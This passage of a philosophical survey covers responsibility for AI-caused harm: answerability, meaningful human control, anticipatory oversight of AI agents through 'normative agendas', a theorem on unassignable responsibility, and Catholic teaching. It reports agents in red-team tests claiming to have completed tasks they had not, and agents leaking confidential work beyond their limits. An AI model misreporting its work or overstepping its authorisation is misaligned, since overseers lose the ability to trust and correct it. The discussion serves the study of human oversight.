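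Asking about control has the practical advantage that people can find out how often the system makes mistakes, and whether a caseworker can catch them in three minutes, before a family loses its income. But the question of blame remains, because somebody usually had the job of providing the missing control. At the agency, that was the director who set the quota. Even a system with an acceptable level of risk will harm some people. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would class that harm as blameless, which leaves open whether anyone owes those people an explanation.

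### Too many people to answer

Maximilian Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that harm caused by AI leaves an abundance of responsible people rather than a gap in responsibility. By "responsible" he means answerable, and he holds that people can be answerable without having done anything wrong.

Kiener's main example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. Williams used the case to describe agent-regret, the sorrow of a person who wishes his own actions had not contributed to such an outcome. Kiener argues that the driver would disrespect the parents and add to the harm if he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. They are entitled to ask what happened and what precautions he took, and to hear him acknowledge his part in it. He owes them an answer even if he can only say that he did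 his best and that the accident was beyond his control.

Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. A person is answerable for a harm if:

1. she caused it or contributed to causing it, and
2. she already had an obligation to guard against that type of harm.

She does not have to be at fault. The idea resembles strict liability in law, except that the driver can avoid blame by showing that he took proper care, which is no defence under strict liability.

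Kiener supports this with a point from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. A parent who had reason to take the children to the beach today but didn't now has reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The lorry driver had reason to keep the child safe. He can no longer do that, and answering the parents is part of the next best thing. Kiener says this is the best explanation of what the driver owes, though not a conclusive argument.

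With AI, many people can meet both conditions. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs software that speeds up a car when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly on wet roads. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole crash, because sharing responsibility with others does not reduce anyone's share. A smaller contribution may weaken someone's duty to answer, or mean that the victims should approach others first, but it does not remove the duty. In another version, Dan's settings cause the crash, and Carol's faulty backup system would have caused it if they had not. Carol then has nothing to answer for, because her system did not contribute.

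A post on the Blog of the APA (2023) describes how hard it is to divide blame in percentages between the developers of automated decision systems and the institutions that use them. Kiener's account avoids that difficulty for answerability, though people who must share the cost of compensation will still need a way to divide it. At the benefits agency, the engineers, the director and the caseworker would each owe the family a full answer, even in the altered story, where none of them did anything wrong.

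This creates a different problem, because victims cannot realistically question everyone who contributed to a large AI system, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that someone can solve this by volunteering. David Enoch had already argued that the lorry driver is not responsible immediately after the accident but can, and should, become responsible by taking responsibility. The usual objection is that people cannot create responsibility just by declaring it. Kiener replies that the volunteer was answerable all along, and that by stepping forward she allows others to question her without treating her unfairly. This works if the director steps forward, but less well if nobody does or if the director suggests that the caseworker volunteer.

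David Shoemaker denies that the lorry driver is answerable. In his view, people answer for harm that reflects their judgment, and this driver has no reason to drive differently in future. A person also needs an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what she is doing, and she has no such opportunity if she cannot foresee the harm. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reply that she had an earlier opportunity, when she chose her precautions.

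They apply this to a researcher whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Suppose it exposes a colleague's confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen. She owes the colleague an answer even if her instructions were sound, because her role required her to protect confidential work. If her instructions were careless, she may also be to blame. If the product failed to follow good instructions, the provider has to answer, and she and the provider may both be fully answerable for the same leak.

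The reply to Shoemaker depends on describing the harm broadly. The researcher took precautions against leaks in general, but she could not take any against this particular leak. If the description is broad enough, almost anyone who works with AI will be answerable for almost anything it does. Kiener limits the general obligation to the risks normally associated with an activity. This limit helps with leaks and car crashes, but it helps less when a new kind of system fails in a way nobody yet associates with it.

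Someone who believes in the gap can also object that Kiener has changed the subject, because Matthias and Sparrow wanted to know who is to blame. Kiener responds that people with a fair way of answering to one another would have no obvious need for blame unless their questions uncovered a fault. This puts him close to those who think the gap in blame is harmless. His reply also depends on how victims react, and the evidence Danaher cited for his retribution gap suggests that some would still want someone punished.

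Trystan Goetze's idea of moral entanglement, which he applied to AI in 2022, also concerns people who are not at fault. Goetze thinks computing professionals are so closely connected to the systems they build that they should take responsibility for the harm those systems do, much as a parent might pay for a window her child has broken. Williams described what such a person feels, whereas Goetze is concerned with what she should take responsibility for. Kiener thinks the engineers are answerable whether or not they choose to take responsibility. Applying Goetze's view requires a way to judge how close the connection must be. An engineer who wrote the rule about late wages seems entangled with the family's loss, but it is less clear that the engineer who designed the login page is.

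Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, draws on Karl-Otto Apel and Iris Marion Young to argue that people share a responsibility to examine whether AI systems, and the rules that govern them, are just. Young was writing about exploitation in companies, where individuals can excuse themselves by saying that they did not know, worked for someone else, or had no power to change anything. Shared responsibility gives citizens a reason to ask, for example, why an agency is allowed to give its caseworkers three minutes for each file. It does not identify whom a family should contact about a decision, and Buddeberg means it to supplement individual responsibility, not replace it.

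### Blaming the machine or the organisation

People often blame companies, although companies have no feelings of their own. Danaher reports that Christian List, a philosopher who works on group agency, suggested in 2021 that some AI systems may be enough like such groups to bear a form of moral and legal responsibility. If List is right, Sparrow was too quick to rule out holding the machine responsible.

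A machine would have to meet demanding conditions before anyone could reasonably blame it. According to Buddeberg, most philosophers think that AI systems lack freedom, the ability to act for reasons, and higher-level intentionality (roughly, the ability to have attitudes about attitudes, such as a belief about what someone else wants). The handbook chapter requires that the machine can weigh its options and decide between them, that it has the relevant knowledge, and that other people's reactions can affect it physically or mentally. Feeling pain would not be enough, since dogs feel pain and nobody holds a dog responsible for knocking over a vase with its tail. Sparrow's conditions, as Oimann and Tollon report them, are stricter. The machine would need inner states as complex as a human being's and would have to express them in ways that make the same moral demands on us as other people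 do.

Crying out after falling down the stairs would not be enough for a robot to meet these conditions. But the handbook chapter does not rule out that machines could one day feel pain. It describes a thought experiment in which a scientist replaces a person's cells one at a time with microchips that do exactly what the cells did, and raises the question of whether it would still be absurd to think that a robot could feel pain. Even if robots did feel pain, the chapter predicts that people would be slow to give up the old practice of holding only humans responsible.

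Blaming a company affects people who can feel ashamed, lose money or change its policy. List's comparison therefore may not show that feelings are unnecessary for responsibility, even though companies themselves have none. If a company's moral agency reduces to that of its members, as Porter and colleagues hold, the comparison does not support blaming a machine, which has no members. List needs the stronger claim that a group can be a responsible agent in its own right.

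That claim is more useful when applied to the benefits agency than to its software. The agency can investigate what happened, apologise, repay the family and change the quota, none of which the system can do by itself. Sven Nyholm makes a related proposal, which Danaher summarises as the view that people can be responsible for machines they supervise, just as they can be for people they supervise. Staff might try to avoid blame by pointing to the agency, but if responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided up, blaming the agency does not excuse anyone inside it. Whether the law should treat an AI system as a person, or make someone pay even if they were not at fault, is a separate question.

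The table applies each position to the family, first in the original case and then in the altered one, where everyone took proper care.

| Position | Who answers to the family, and for what | If everyone took proper care |
|---|---|---|
| Risk knowingly taken (Himmelreich; *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*) | The director, for exposing families to errors he should have known about | Perhaps still the director, for an error of a foreseeable kind |
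| No gap to fill (Tigard) | Anyone to whom the family can trace the error, for his or her part in it | Nobody is to blame, and it is a mistake to demand that someone should be |
| Old or harmless gap (Königs, Demirtas) | The people at fault, as with any other office error | Nobody is to blame, and this is not a moral problem in itself |
| Welcome gap (Danaher) | The people at fault, because the family's entitlement was not a tragic choice | The argument does not apply, for the same reason |
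| Missing control (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp) | The director, for a quota that left the caseworker unable to check files | Nobody, if the remaining risk was acceptable |
| Abundance (Kiener) | The engineers, the director and the caseworker, each for the whole loss | The same people, without blame |
| Moral entanglement (Goetze) | The engineers, for what their system did | The engineers, who should take responsibility without being at fault |
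| Shared responsibility (Buddeberg) | The people at fault for the error, and citizens together for the rules that allowed it | Citizens together, for examining whether the rules are just |
| Responsible group or machine (List) | The agency as a body, for how it made the decision; the software only if it met the conditions for responsibility | The agency may still owe an explanation, but blame would need some fault in how it acted |

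## Meaningful human control, over single decisions and over AI agents

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think the real problem with autonomous machines is a lack of control. If they are right, it matters what kind of control people need, and a common answer is "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from the political debate about autonomous weapons, where the campaign group Article 36 argued that humans, not computers, should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force. Many governments and scholars adopted the phrase before anyone had a detailed theory of what it meant.

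### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to supply that theory. They first explain why a human in the loop may control very little. A soldier whose only task is to press a button when a light comes on has too little information and too few options. Someone else may strongly influence what a machine does but misjudge its capabilities. It would be unfair to hold such people responsible just because they were present, and courts might refuse to convict them, since criminal law usually requires knowledge and intention.

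The theory extends Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control from one person's mind to the whole system of people, machines and procedures that produces a decision. It sets two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

A system tracks a human reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt this condition from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. In their example, a television viewer sees Federer serving for the match at Wimbledon, switches off and concludes that Federer has won. But rain has stopped play, and the channel is showing the previous year's final between the same two players. Federer then wins this year's final as well. The viewer's belief is true and he has good grounds for it, but he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost, so according to Nozick he does not know that Federer won.

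Tracking a reason similarly requires two conditionals to hold:

1. If the reason for an action were present, the system would take the action.
2. If the reason were absent, the system would not take it.

Both must hold in a wide range of circumstances, not only in those that have occurred. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It made no mistakes, but it worked by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A good record is therefore weak evidence of tracking if the past cases all share the same accidental feature. A better test is to change only the reason and see whether the output changes.

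A weapon has to track both the facts and the commander's reasons. If children were at the target, it would have to detect them and hold fire because the commander has a moral reason not to kill them.

Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and be in a position to bear moral responsibility for it. The name comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, whose responsibility for a crash traces back to his choice to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to several people. Modern aircraft have systems that swerve to avoid a collision faster than a pilot can think. The pilot has a duty to check beforehand, or have someone check for him, that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do. If he neglects this, his responsibility for a crash traces back to the missed check. If he checks but a designer or mechanic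 has let him down, responsibility may trace back to them instead. Designers also have a duty to build systems that users can check.

### Close and distant reasons

In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) discuss cars that can switch between human and automated driving, such as a Tesla with Autopilot. They start with John Michon's model from traffic psychology, which divides driving into planning the trip, choosing manoeuvres and operating the vehicle. They read the model as implying that someone controls a car if it responds to her wishes at any of these levels. They think this is too lenient, because a passenger who only types in a destination would count as being in control.

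They propose sorting reasons by how close they are to the action. A proximal reason is narrow and immediate, such as a reason to brake now or let this pedestrian cross. A distal reason is broader and further away in time, such as a plan, a value or a social norm. In Baum and colleagues' summary of the example, a car can respond perfectly to every reason to slow down, merge or yield and still fail to track the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. It might make every manoeuvre correctly on an icy main road that the driver would have avoided.

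Mecacci and Santoni de Sio count the reasons of road designers and policy-makers, and society's traffic norms, as well as the drivers' own reasons. A car that people drive less can therefore be under more human control, if it responds better to all these reasons together.

They also describe how tracing fails in such cars because the party that understands the car is not the one that accepts responsibility for it. The manufacturer knows the limits of the automation but uses its terms and conditions to shift responsibility to the driver. The driver accepts that responsibility but overestimates both the car and her own ability to take over from it.

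### The two conditions at the benefits agency

The caseworker's agency should stop a benefit only when the household has other income. The software recommended stopping the family's payments although they had none, so its recommendation did not track that reason. The caseworker is part of the system too, so her review could have made the final decision track it. But she did not open the file, so she would have approved the recommendation whether or not the file contained a letter from the former employer. For families with late wages, the agency fails the tracking condition even though a human approves every decision.

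Tracing is harder to judge. The engineers understood the weakness but did not know about the quota. The caseworker knew that she was supposed to catch errors but not where to look for them, a split like the one between the car's manufacturer and its driver. The director, however, had both the authority and the manual, and could have understood the problem if he had read past the summary. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio at one point define tracing as requiring a person with the *capacity* to understand the system, which the director had. When they discuss accidents, they seem to require someone who actually understands it, which he did not. Requiring actual understanding protects families better, but requiring only the capacity makes it harder for a director to escape responsibility by not reading the manual.

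An arrangement can meet either condition without the other. Suppose the director reads the whole manual, accepts responsibility in writing for errors, and changes nothing. Tracing succeeds because someone now understands the system and answers for it, but families with late wages still lose their benefits, so tracking fails.

Suppose instead that the firm corrects the rule in a routine update, and payments stop only when a household really has other income. The engineers who wrote the rule have left, the firm is not responsible under the contract, and nobody at the agency knows how the software works. The system tracks the right reason, but tracing fails. A claimant would probably prefer this agency to the one with the well-informed director. She might change her mind when a new kind of payment appears in the wage records and no one knows enough to notice the resulting errors.

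### Whose reasons, how much tracking, and which meaning

The definition of tracking leaves open whose reasons the system should respond to, as long as they are human. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a system that ignores its operator may still be under meaningful human control if it follows the relevant reasons of its designers or of legislators. They also accept that people can have meaningful control over a system and use the system for bad ends.

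The system at the benefits agency closely tracks the director's wish to clear claims quickly. If he had cut the quota from 160 to 80, his staff would have worked through the claims more slowly. But the system does not track the legislature's reason for creating the benefit, which was to support households without other income. Whether the agency is under meaningful human control therefore depends on which of these reasons is relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that choosing the relevant reason is a moral judgment, and that people who accept their theory can disagree about it.

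Herman Veluwenkamp argued in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022) that a system must track normative reasons, which count for or against an action, and not merely the considerations that motivate someone. The director's haste is not a normative reason if speed does not justify cutting off families who are entitled to support. But this requirement makes it harder to use tracking to decide who is responsible. Many consequentialists think that moral reasons are agent-neutral, which means that a family's hunger gives everyone the same reason to prevent it. If they are right, a system that tracks this reason is not tracking the director's reason in particular, so tracking it cannot show that he is the one responsible.

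Baum and colleagues reply that people have reasons because of their roles. A supervisor, for example, has a duty to her own students, even if students' education matters to everybody. This reply limits the theory to cases where somebody has a suitable role, and it may not identify a single person. The director and the caseworker both have roles that give them reason to protect the family, so tracking that reason would point to both.

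It is also unclear how much tracking is enough. No system responds correctly in every possible situation, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that people may need to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio go further and treat tracking and tracing as criteria that a system can meet to different degrees. This helps engineers compare designs, but a regulator has to decide whether a particular system may be used. If one recommendation in a hundred were wrong, a caseworker with 160 cases a day would see one or two errors daily. Deciding whether that is acceptable requires a view about risk that the theory does not provide.

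People also mean different things by "meaningful human control". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that Roorda, a writer on weapons, thought following NATO's existing procedures for planning attacks would preserve it. Others, including Asaro, insisted that an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Under the theory of tracking and tracing, an operator's approval is not always necessary and is never enough by itself. Governments that all support meaningful human control may therefore disagree about whether a particular weapon is permissible. The vagueness probably helped the phrase spread, but anyone who writes it into a rule has to say which meaning they intend.

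### Why approving each step fails for AI agents

An overseer can approve each decision only if the system produces separate decisions to approve. An AI agent instead takes many small actions in a row. Baum and colleagues illustrate the problem with the Secretary Agent, which works for the leader of a research group. They call her the principal, meaning the person who delegates the work. The agent drafts routine replies, arranges meetings, declines unimportant requests and passes difficult ones to her.

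If the principal approved every action, she would have to do much of the work she had delegated. She could instead check overall patterns from time to time, but she would then discover some harm only after it had happened.

Even if the principal had time to review each of the agent's decisions, she could miss a pattern across them. Over a week, the agent declines a series of meetings, each for a good reason, such as a taken slot, a marginal topic or a person she did not know. Most of the refusals go to students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice, after journalists and collaborators have filled the diary. The principal is committed to mentoring and would reject this pattern if she saw it, but she could have approved every refusal. Similarly, the agent might send a confidential, unpublished manuscript to half a dozen researchers, each with a reasonable claim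 to see it, and end up circulating it more widely than she would have allowed.

Each refusal responds to a good proximal reason, but the week as a whole fails to track a distal one, her commitment to her students. She might notice the pattern by the tenth refusal, though a procedure that shows her one request at a time does little to help.

Approval still makes sense for single actions with serious consequences, such as sending a manuscript outside the group. Baum and colleagues call this kind of intervention reactive oversight. They argue that an agent also needs anticipatory oversight, in which the principal sets conditions before the agent starts work.

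They take this partly from Thomas Sheridan's theory of how people supervise automated machines. Sheridan's supervisor plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors the work, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. Monitoring becomes less useful as the machine does more by itself, so the supervisor has to do most of the useful work before and after the task. Managers delegate similarly, by setting goals in advance and assessing the results later. But a human secretary learns what matters to the group through training and conversation, and her manager can ask whether she understands why a rule exists. Baum and colleagues argue that nobody can rely on an AI agent to learn this way, so the principal has to state her reasons.

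### The normative agenda

Baum and colleagues call the resulting document a normative agenda. It sets out the principal's distal reasons in a form the agent can track and the principal can later inspect and revise. It consists of purposes, authorisation boundaries, considerations and escalation triggers.

The purposes are the aims the agent should pursue, including which takes priority when two conflict. The principal might write that the agent should keep up with her correspondence but put student supervision before interviews. Authorisation boundaries are the limits on what the agent may do. It might be free to decline meetings but not to send unpublished work to anyone outside the group. The considerations are the values, commitments and institutional norms that should guide it where the rules give no clear answer. Escalation triggers are the conditions under which it should hand a matter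 back to her, for example when a request is unfamiliar, the stakes are high, or it has turned down the same student three times.

The agenda cannot be a complete list of rules, because the principal can't think of every exception beforehand. For example, she may let the agent decline unsolicited requests from the press, but this permission doesn't apply if the journalist is an old collaborator. Her roles supply much of the agenda's content before she writes anything, because she already has duties to her students, her university and whoever funds the research. These duties can conflict, as when a student needs urgent help on the day a report is due to the funder.

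The agenda has no effect unless developers make the agent follow it, using some combination of three methods that Baum and colleagues describe. Developers can train the agent to respond to the right reasons, build limits into its decision process, or restrict it from outside, for example by cutting off its access to parts of a network.

The principal then goes through a cycle that starts with the specification phase, in which she writes the agenda, perhaps testing a draft on simulated cases. During runtime the agent works under this agenda. In the inspection phase she examines what the agent did and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues call this a spiral, because each round should leave the agenda more precise. A round can take place within a single session or cover months of work.

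Inspection can show the principal something she cared about but never wrote down. In the example, she discovers her own rule about students when she sees how many the agent has turned away. Inspection can also reveal cases where the agenda left unclear which of two considerations mattered more. It also lets the people affected object, if they have a recognised right to do so and the means to use it.

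The cycle depends on three requirements for the design of the system:

- *Articulability:* the principal must be able to express her reasons with their exceptions and relative weight. A closed list of rules fails this requirement even if the agent behaves correctly in each case.
- *Inspectability:* a person must be able to compare what the agent did over many actions with the agenda. A million justifications that no human has time to read would not count.
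- *Modifiability:* changes to the agenda must reach the agent reliably and soon enough to matter. A system that needs complete retraining after every revision fails.

These three requirements concern the agenda as something that people can write, check and change. The agent must also actually track it.

### How the agenda can fail, and when to wait

A failure can occur at each stage, and Baum and colleagues use the stage to work out who must answer for it. A *specification failure* occurs when the principal leaves out something her role required, such as her duty to supervise students. In a *translation failure*, her agenda is suitable but the system does not turn it into something the agent can use. It might reduce a duty to protect unpublished work to a search for the word "confidential". A *compliance failure* occurs when the agent departs from the agenda because the safeguards do not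 enforce it. In an *inspection failure*, nobody properly compares the agent's actions with the agenda.

The principal answers for poor specification and careless inspection, and may also be to blame for them. The provider answers for failures of translation and compliance, and for inspections that fail because the records are unreadable, since that is a design fault. These categories are useful because each suggests a different repair, but they may be hard to tell apart in practice. For example, when an agent forwards a manuscript, the provider can say that the instruction was vague, and the principal can say that any competent system would have understood it.

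Sometimes harm occurs although nothing failed. The principal is then still answerable for it without being at fault, under Kiener's strict moral answerability.

Baum and colleagues conclude that if high-risk agents need this kind of oversight and their designs cannot meet the three requirements, people should delay using them until the designs do. They think existing systems probably do not meet the requirements in any demanding sense. As evidence, they cite Shapira and colleagues, who tested agents in live use by trying to make them fail and catalogued eleven kinds of failure. Some agents reported that they had completed a task when they had not, which is a particular problem for inspection because a principal who reads only the agent's reports would find nothing wrong.

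The case for delay depends on its first premise, that high-risk agents need anticipatory oversight. The argument shows why approving each step and checking patterns afterwards both have serious limits. It does not rule out that another safeguard could make a particular agent acceptable, such as restricting it to actions that people can easily reverse. Baum and colleagues have not tested whether principals who write agendas catch more problems than those who do not, and they list how people would write and inspect agendas as open questions. They also leave open whether using an agent that fails the requirements would break Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

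Moral luck raises a further difficulty. Suppose two research leaders write the same agenda with equal care, and only one receives the unusual message that leads to a leak. Baum and colleagues accept that luck still plays a part, now in whether an agenda happened to cover the cases that came up. They say the principal is answerable however the cases turn out, and that luck affects only whether she can justify or excuse what happened. But on Kiener's account, people answer for harm they contributed to, and the luckier leader has contributed to none. Hindsight may add to the unfairness, because once the leak has happened, the need for the missing instruction will look obvious.

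The worry about oversight in name only is more serious in practice. An organisation can produce agendas, logs and inspection reports without anyone using them to change what the agent does. Baum and colleagues call this oversight theatre. They admit that their requirements can expose it but not prevent it, and say that organisations must treat the principal's time as essential. The caseworker's agency could easily fail to do so if it replaced her software with an agent, let her write an excellent agenda, and then gave her the same three minutes to inspect a week of its work.

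The theory only partly covers the benefits agency, because Baum and colleagues restrict it to one person who supervises one or more agents. They leave aside cases where the principal is an institution, where several people share the oversight, or where agents negotiate with one another. Large organisations are likely to face all three.

### The Accountability Horizon

In an April 2026 preprint, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that in some groups of people and AI agents, no acceptable way of assigning responsibility exists. The groups must contain a loop in which humans and machines influence one another. For example, a doctor reviews a recommendation, and her response changes what the diagnostic software produces next. The proof treats responsibility for each type of outcome as something to divide into shares, and it assumes four axioms:

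1. *Attributability:* only a participant whose actions affect the chance of an outcome can have a share of responsibility for it.
2. *Foreseeability Bound:* a participant's share cannot be larger than the probability of the outcome, given what the participant did and knew at the time.
3. *Non-Vacuity:* at least one participant's share must reach some fixed minimum.
4. *Completeness:* the shares must add up to 1.

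An AI agent's autonomy score is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. The first measures how often the agent acts outside the range of actions its supervisor would approve, and the second measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let *A* be the lowest autonomy score among the AI agents in these loops, and let *k* be the number of participants, human and artificial, in the smallest loop. By the theorem, if *A* is greater than 1 − 1/*k*, no division of responsibility satisfies all four axioms. Tibebu and Shemtaga call this threshold the Accountability Horizon.

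In the main step of the proof, some of what each AI agent does is hidden from everyone else in the loop, so no participant can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − *A*. The Foreseeability Bound limits each participant's share of responsibility to the same value, so the *k* shares add up to at most *k*(1 − *A*). With three participants and *A* = 0.7, each can bear at most 0.3, for a total of at most 0.9. Completeness requires the shares to add up to 1, so at least a tenth of the responsibility is left unassigned. The contradiction does not depend on Non-Vacuity.

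Tibebu and Shemtaga say that better record-keeping or an audit board would not help unless it also made the agents less autonomous. In their invented example of a hospital, *A* is 0.175, well below the threshold of about 0.667. Their example of a trading firm comes close, at 0.621. They also simulated 3,000 randomly generated groups, and the results matched the theorem. They acknowledge that this checks the model's consistency, not whether it describes real organisations.

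They trace the impossibility to Completeness, which makes responsibility a whole that individuals must divide between them. Baum and colleagues deny that responsibility works like this, writing that it is "not a pie". Tibebu and Shemtaga defend Completeness partly by appealing to joint and several liability, under which a court can hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of an indivisible harm. But that rule seems to count against Completeness, because if three defendants are each liable for the whole, their shares do not add up to 1.

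Completeness leads to the contradiction only in combination with the Foreseeability Bound, which is the less plausible of the two. Someone who foresaw a small chance of harm may still have a large share of the responsibility, even if people are not to blame for what they could not have foreseen. If the driver with epilepsy had a one in a hundred chance of causing an accident, the Foreseeability Bound would limit her to a hundredth of the responsibility, even if nobody else could have foreseen the accident any better. The axioms therefore conflict in her case, although it involves no AI and no loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that a full division of responsibility is always possible where there are no loops, but their argument assumes that the participants' chances of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 1, which they do not in the driver's case.

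The proof also leaves out many people whom others would hold responsible. It covers only outcomes that nobody outside the loop can affect, so by definition anyone outside has no share of the responsibility. At a real agency, the director who bought the system and set the quota would be outside the loop, although he could have switched the system off. The theorem therefore can't show that nobody is responsible for what an organisation's agents do.

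It does, however, give shares to the machines. In the hospital example, the loop contains one doctor and two AI systems. The doctor's share can be at most 0.825, so the rest must go to the software. On the standard view that Porter and colleagues follow, software cannot be responsible for anything, so this example would violate Completeness, even though Tibebu and Shemtaga place it safely below the threshold.

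The theorem also doesn't limit accountability in Bovens's sense. A parliament can require the director to explain what happened and correct it without first working out his percentage of the responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves say that the impossibility disappears if Attributability requires only that the group as a whole helped to cause the outcome. The benefits agency would clearly meet that condition.

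## What Vatican documents say about responsibility for AI decisions

The Catholic Church teaches that software cannot have a share of the responsibility for what a group does, whereas Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem assigns it one. Vatican diplomats and popes have applied the Church's view to autonomous weapons since 2014, and more recently to courts and public offices. They are mainly concerned that people should not hand over decisions they ought to make themselves, and that someone should answer for what a machine does with the tasks it is given.

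### How much authority the texts have

Catholics owe different Vatican texts different degrees of assent. The Magisterium, the teaching authority of the pope and bishops, carries the most weight when it defines a dogma. None of the texts on AI defines one. An encyclical, a letter in which a pope teaches the whole Church and often the wider public, is among the most authoritative forms of his ordinary teaching. *Lumen Gentium* (1964), a constitution of the Second Vatican Council, asks Catholics to give such teaching a "religious submission" of mind and will, which is less than the assent of faith they owe to a dogma.

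*Antiqua et Nova* is a note by two Vatican departments, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education. Pope Francis approved it in January 2025, so it shares in his ordinary teaching, but it ranks below an encyclical. A pope's address to a visiting group usually ranks lower still. A Vatican diplomat at the United Nations states the position of the Holy See, the Church's central government, but does not teach doctrine.

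Besides the type of document, *Lumen Gentium* also tells Catholics to consider how often a pope repeats a teaching and how he words it. Leo XIV, for example, has repeated parts of his encyclical on AI in several addresses. Catholics who accept a moral principle can still disagree about how to apply it. They may agree that people must answer for killing but disagree about whether a treaty is the best way to hold them accountable. That question depends on facts about states and weapons, so a pope's judgment on it is more open to dispute.

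### Voluntary action in Aquinas and the Catechism

The texts presuppose an account of action that Thomas Aquinas developed from Aristotle in the thirteenth century. In the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas calls an act voluntary if it starts within the agent and the agent knows the end he is acting for. A human being uses reason to deliberate about how to reach that end, then chooses by an act of the will that follows reason's judgment.

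Aquinas asked whether anything without reason can choose. He compared animals whose clever behavior looks like choice to arrows and to clocks and other machines, which don't choose anything. An arrow flies straight because an archer aimed it, and a clock moves in an orderly way because its maker designed it to. The popes say something similar when they call AI systems tools, although a system that learns, unlike a clock, can do things its maker never planned.

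People can also be responsible for what they fail to do. If a ship sinks because the helmsman stopped steering, Aquinas holds him responsible only if he could have steered and had a duty to. If nobody had entrusted him with the helm, he would not be responsible, even if the ship sank because he was away from the helm. The caseworker at the benefits agency had a duty to catch errors. Whether she is responsible for the family's loss depends on whether she could have caught this error in three minutes.

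Ignorance excuses some people. In one of Aquinas's examples, an archer takes proper care but kills a passer-by involuntarily because he does not know that anyone is on the road. But ignorance is voluntary if someone avoids finding out in order to have an excuse, or neglects to learn what he can and should know. Aquinas would not accept the director's ignorance as a full excuse, whether he read only the summary of the manual out of laziness or to avoid bad news.

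Conscience and prudence, two other terms from Aquinas, appear often in the Vatican's writing on AI. Conscience is the act of applying moral knowledge to something one has done or is about to do. Prudence is the virtue of reasoning well about what to do in particular circumstances and then acting on that reasoning. A caseworker may know all the benefit rules and still need prudence to recognise that one family's file is unusual.

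The *Catechism of the Catholic Church* (1992) teaches, in its paragraphs on freedom, that people are responsible for their acts to the extent that the acts are voluntary. Under paragraph 1735, factors such as ignorance, inadvertence, duress, fear and habit can reduce or remove imputability, the extent to which an act counts against the person who did it. Paragraph 1736 adds that an act can be indirectly voluntary if it results from negligence, as when a driver causes an accident because he never learned the traffic laws.

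Under paragraph 1737 of the Catechism, an unintended bad effect is imputable only if it was foreseeable and the person could have avoided it. A drunk driver who kills someone meets both conditions. So does the director, because the manual described the problem with late wages and he could have lowered the quota. The caseworker worked under pressure and had probably got used to approving recommendations, and under the Catechism both facts can reduce her guilt.

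Paragraph 1738 states that everyone has a natural right to be recognized as a free and responsible being. The popes rely on a similar idea when they object to software that treats a person as a set of data.

### From autonomous weapons to other decisions

In May 2014, states held their first expert meeting on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, who represented the Holy See in Geneva, argued that decisions over life and death call for human qualities such as compassion. He said that human involvement in these decisions was essential and that autonomous weapons could never replace moral reasoning. His argument applies even to a weapon that follows the laws of war perfectly, because it would still lack compassion.

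Pope Francis wrote in his message for the World Day of Peace in January 2024 that autonomous weapons can never be morally responsible subjects, and he called for human oversight of them.

In June 2024 Pope Francis became the first pope to address a G7 summit, where he extended the argument beyond weapons. He distinguished between choosing and deciding. A machine makes a technical choice among several possibilities, using either fixed criteria or statistics. Human beings also choose, but they "in their hearts are capable of deciding". He said a decision requires practical evaluation, and he connected it with *phronesis*, the Greek term for practical wisdom, which Latin writers translated as prudence.

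Francis used "choice" more loosely than Aquinas, who denied that machines choose. But they agree on the main point, because what Francis called a decision involves the reason and will that Aquinas thought necessary for a choice.

One of Francis's examples was software that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend, to help a judge decide whether to allow home confinement. He worried that a judge who relies on such a prediction may in effect leave the final decision to the machine. He also objected that the prediction is based on data about the past, whereas people develop and can act in surprising ways.

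Francis called on the G7 leaders to preserve proper human control over the choices AI systems make, and ultimately to ban lethal autonomous weapons. His distinction supports the first demand but also shows how hard it is to meet. A judge who signs whatever the software recommends has formally decided, but his signature may involve hardly any practical evaluation. The same is true of the caseworker's click.

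### *Antiqua et Nova*

The 2025 note begins by comparing human intelligence with AI, which it says has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think". It describes human intelligence as belonging to the whole person, who has a body, grows up among other people and seeks the truth. Because AI lacks this background, the Vatican concludes that it imitates only some of what human intelligence produces.

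Paragraph 39 of the note says that between a machine and a human being, "only the latter is truly a moral agent", because only a human being decides freely and accepts the consequences. The note puts moral responsibility first because people design AI systems and decide what to use them for, and because only people have a conscience and enough self-awareness to follow it.

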